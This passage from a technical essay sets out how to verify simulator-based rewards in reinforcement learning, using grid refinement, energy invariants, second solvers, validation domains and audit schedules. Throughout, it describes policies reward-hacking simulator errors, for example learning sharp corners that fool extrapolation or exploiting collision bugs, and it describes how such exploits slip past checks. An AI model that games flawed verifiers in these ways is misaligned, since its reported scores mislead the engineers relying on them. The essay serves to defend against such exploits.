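The formulas hold only in the asymptotic range, where the grids are fine enough for the error to shrink at a steady rate. A common test for this can be weak evidence. As described in NPARC Alliance's *Examining Spatial (Grid) Convergence*, a tutorial on a NASA website, it divides the index for the two coarser grids by r^p times the index for the two finer ones, and a result near 1 is taken to mean that the grids are fine enough. The tutorial's example, the air inlet of a supersonic aircraft, gives 1.002. But if p comes from the same three grids, the expression simplifies to f₁/f₂, so it is close to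 1 whenever the two finest results are close. An automated check would do better to compare the observed order with the theoretical one. If the solver is second-order, A's observed order of 1.17 is a sign that its grids may be too coarse.

Halving the grid spacing in three dimensions gives eight times as many cells, and about 16 times the work if the time step has to halve too. By contrast, adding runs on grids with two and four times the spacing increases the work of a steady simulation by only 1/8 + 1/64, or about 14 percent. A verifier could therefore run both coarser grids for every reward, provided that they are still in the asymptotic range.

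### How a search defeats grid refinement

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025) expresses numerical error as a plus-or-minus band because its sign isn't known in advance. That is reasonable for a design that an engineer chose for reasons other than its simulated score, but not for the winner of a search. In the earlier example of 10,000 equally strong brackets, a band of two standard deviations covers the error of about 95 percent of them. The winner's error averages 3.85 standard deviations, so the band almost certainly doesn't cover it. An audit of randomly chosen brackets would miss this problem because the band covers most of their errors.

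The formulas also assume a smooth solution, and a policy can gain by choosing designs that don't have one. For example, in the equations of elasticity, an L-shaped bracket with a perfectly sharp inner corner has infinite stress at that corner, and each halving of the cells raises the computed stress by about 37 percent. Three successively finer grids might give stresses of 100, 137 and 188. The formula for the order then gives −0.46, and Richardson extrapolation gives a stress of about zero. A policy rewarded for low extrapolated stress would learn to make sharp corners, an exploit that exists only because of the extrapolation.

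The remedy is not to extrapolate when the observed order of convergence is implausible. Roache notes that observed orders can fall below 1, and even below zero. Shock waves in a gas also limit extrapolation, which the NPARC Alliance considers invalid near a shock but still usable for totals over the whole flow.

Three grids can also agree perfectly and all be wrong, as they would for cos(200πx), which defeated the sampled check in the AlphaEvolve section. Grids with spacings of 0.04, 0.02 and 0.01 all give an average of 1 instead of zero, so the results show no grid error. The grids fail together because they share points. The refinement ratio doesn't have to be 2, and the NPARC tutorial accepts any ratio of at least 1.1, so a verifier could draw the ratio at random for each submission. That would make the reward slightly noisy, but the noise is usually less harmful than an undetected error.

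Making every grid extremely fine does not solve the problem. It takes more computing time, and *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3* explains that round-off error eventually grows as the spacing shrinks and can exceed the discretization error.

### Conservation laws and other invariants

Some checks need only one grid. A real system conserves energy and momentum, so a simulation that creates either contains an error. Roache describes such a method for fluid flow, which calculates the kinetic energy imbalance in a solution. The imbalance must vanish as the grid gets finer, so any remainder indicates numerical error.

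Engineers want to know the error in a quantity such as the lift of a wing, not the imbalance itself, so they must run full grid studies to establish how it relates to that error. Roache sees the imbalance as useful for families of similar problems, where one such study could serve hundreds or thousands of runs. A policy in training keeps producing designs outside the family, so the relationship would need rechecking on the newest ones.

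*Diagnosing Faults in Reinforcement Learning Simulators with Canonical Polynomial Invariants* (Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael, September 2026) automates the search for such laws. An invariant is a polynomial in the simulator's variables that is always zero, such as cos²θ + sin²θ − 1, or that stays constant during a motion, such as energy. The method tests recorded motion against the invariants of a correct simulator and reports which ones fail. It can also recover the faulty simulator's own energy formula and identify the incorrect constant from it.

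The test used 15 faults planted in two standard control tasks, the two-link pendulum Acrobot and the robot arm Reacher. The faults included a mass of 1.3 instead of 1.0, a missing term in the equations and swapped sensor readings. Without measurement noise, the method detected all 15 and identified the broken invariant each time. With a little noise, it detected 12. An ordinary statistical test did almost as well when given the same invariants (14 of 15 without noise), so the benefit comes mainly from knowing which invariants to check.

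The standard version of Acrobot shows how a coarse time step can make an energy test useless. At its step of 0.2 seconds, the energy of a correct simulation drifts by 0.36 percent, which hides even a 30 percent error in a link's mass or length. At 0.05 seconds, the drift is about 800 times smaller and the test detects errors of 0.1 percent. Any energy test has to tolerate the drift of a correct simulation, and a policy can exploit any error that stays within that tolerance.

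Successful training is poor evidence that a simulator is right. Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael gave a policy extra reward for approaching a target energy, which they calculated from simulators with the wrong mass. Mass errors of up to 100 percent barely changed how fast the policy learned.

Their method doesn't cover walking robots and other systems with a lot of contact, which is where many physics-engine exploits occur. A cruder test would still work there:

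energy at the end − energy at the start ≤ work done by the motors

A verifier can add up the motors' work during the episode and reject any run whose energy gain exceeds that work by more than the normal drift. This should catch Sims's twitching swimmers and the jumpers that a collision bug threw into the air.

An energy test can't catch every error, and Gebrekidan and Gebrerufael acknowledge that passing it is only a necessary condition. Even for a checkerboard pattern, the forces in a finite element solution balance and the work done by the load equals the stored energy. A simulator with the wrong friction can also satisfy every conservation law.

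### Independent solvers and guaranteed bounds

A second solver can catch an exploit if its errors differ from those of the first. Two finite element programs from different companies would both overestimate the stiffness of a checkerboard pattern if both used four-node elements, so the second solver should use a different method, or at least different elements.

The verifier can include the second score in the reward or use it only to check the winner. For the 10,000 equal brackets, suppose that both solvers have independent errors of the same size. If the search maximizes the lower of the two scores, the winner's expected overestimate falls from 3.85 to about 2.4 standard deviations. If the search uses only the first solver and the second scores just the winner, the second score is right on average, because its errors did not affect which bracket won. Once the second solver contributes to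 the reward, the policy can learn to exploit both, so at least one accurate solver should be kept out of the reward and used only for audits.

A guaranteed bound on a simulator's error is stronger evidence than a second simulator's result. Interval arithmetic bounds round-off error. For discretization error in an elastic structure under a fixed load, a classical theorem shows that any pattern of internal forces that balances the load gives a stiffness no higher than the true one. Ordinary finite elements approximate the displacements instead, so their errors make structures look too stiff.

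The theorem distinguishes between the designs in the checkerboard section. In parallel bars that fill half the space, the forces can run along the bars, which guarantees half the stiffness of solid material. In a checkerboard, the forces have to cross empty cells or pass through corners, so the guaranteed stiffness is close to zero. Computing a good force pattern takes a second calculation, and few problems have such a convenient theorem. The bound also applies only to the equations, so it would be the same even if the real bracket had cracked welds.

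### Acceptance windows in current practice

Automated simulation work often relies on a simpler check than these. *MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, October 2026) describes a system in which a language model builds and runs finite element models step by step. A run passed if its result was within 10 percent of a published value, and 16 of 18 runs did. The window is wide because the published values came from particular solvers, element types and grids, and a sound model built with different ones can differ by several percent. In the researchers' experience, sound models fall well inside the window, while real mistakes produce much larger differences.

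That argument is fair for testing whether a model can set up a simulation, as Lei and colleagues did. Three of their passing runs, all on the same tapered beam, were 7 to 8 percent too high. The argument doesn't hold if training uses the same window to judge designs, because a search doesn't produce errors in two well-separated groups, and it gains from every error inside the window. Design A would pass because its medium-grid score is within 10 percent of its fine-grid score, although its extrapolated value is 11 percent below Design B's.

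One of the two failures had a different cause: the system reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign. The error passed a check that the software ran properly, a check of the physics and a review by a second AI model acting as the engineer. Roache notes that users can still misinterpret results from a verified program. *Solution verification* (Roy, 2013) likewise covers the accuracy of inputs and of any processing after the simulation. For a reward, this means testing the whole path from submission to score with cases whose scores are known, including some with negative values. Such a test could have exposed the flaw in the autoconvolution evaluator, which ignored large negative values.

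### Validation against experiment

These numerical checks cannot detect missing physics, such as the cell growth that the genetic circuit simulator leaves out. NASA (2026) warns in the handbook accompanying its standard that a result may stop changing as the grid gets finer and still not be accurate enough, and only a comparison with measurements can show whether it is.

According to the handbook, verification should come before validation, because otherwise a coding error can be mistaken for a modeling error, or an invalid model can appear valid. Engineers should also set the criteria for agreement before they see the data. If they adjust a simulator to match measurements, they should hold back some measurements for the final test. The handbook mentions that machine-learned substitutes for simulators can fit their validation data but do badly elsewhere.

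Measurements have errors too. Roache points out that results differ between wind tunnels and can differ between runs in the same tunnel. Agreement with a more complete simulator is useful, but Roache would call it "justification" of the simpler equations and reserve "validation" for comparison with experiments. By that standard, the quantum-mechanical calculations justified the machine-learned crystal energies but didn't validate them.

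For training, the most useful idea in NASA's standard is the domain of validation, the region of inputs in which a simulator agrees well with reality. The standard requires users to stay inside this region or attach a warning to their results that states which limit they exceeded, by how much and with what consequences. A warning affects a policy only if the reward changes too. Penalizing submissions outside the region, as the plasma controllers' reward did, is safer than leaving them out of training, because the crystal generator drifted toward submissions that were left out. However, a penalty also discourages good designs that nobody has tested.

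When a design has many parameters, the validation domain covers only a small part of the design space. Suppose that experiments cover the middle 80 percent of the range of each of ten parameters. A random design falls inside the tested range on all ten with probability 0.8¹⁰, or 11 percent. The other 89 percent of designs require extrapolation in at least one parameter, which leaves a policy optimized for unusually high scores many designs to exploit outside the tested range.

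### Which checks to run, and when

The table compares the checks by the work they add to a single three-dimensional simulation.

| Check | Extra work per design | When to run it | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufactured solutions | None | Once, and after every change to the program | Large errors that shrink at the proper rate |
| Crash handling, input limits, energy budget | Very little | Every reward | Errors that respect the conservation laws |
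| Two coarser grids | About 14% | Every reward | Details that all three grids miss |
| One finer grid | 8 to 16 simulations | High scorers | Missing physics |
| Second solver | One simulation or more | High scorers and a random sample | Flaws that both solvers share |
| Experiment | Laboratory time and materials | Periodic audit | Designs that nobody builds |

Re-scoring the top candidates was also the best general use of a limited budget in Flynn's genetic circuits. In a search that returns one design, the verifier can keep re-scoring whichever design leads until the leader is one it has already re-scored. GRPO, however, reinforces every submission above the group average, so all of those submissions need the more accurate score. If the verifier corrects only the best of eight, an exploit in second place is still reinforced.

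A random sample of submissions shows how large the error normally is, but it is a weak way to find exploits. If 1 percent of submissions contain an exploit, a random sample of ten includes at least one of them only about 10 percent of the time. The ten highest-scoring submissions probably include several if the exploit raises the score a lot.

The difference between the reward and the more accurate score is worth tracking throughout training. A constant difference does little harm to a ranking, but if the difference grows among the high scorers and not in the random sample, the policy is probably learning to exploit the error. Audits may need to be more frequent late in training, when small false gains influence GRPO more.

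If an audit finds an exploit, the reward should be changed, because the keyword experiments suggest that occasionally mixing in an accurate score is unlikely to be enough. Training can then resume from a checkpoint saved before the difference began to grow, because a policy that has learned an exploit may keep using it.

Physical tests can follow the same plan on a smaller scale. An engineer might build five of the highest-scoring brackets and five ordinary ones. If all ten are 15 percent weaker than predicted, the simulator's equations probably omit something that affects every bracket, and the ranking may still be correct. If only the five highest-scoring brackets are weaker, the search has probably selected designs for which the simulator is wrong. The optimizer's curse alone causes some shortfall among the highest-scoring brackets, so the engineer should check whether the shortfall grows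 from one audit to the next.
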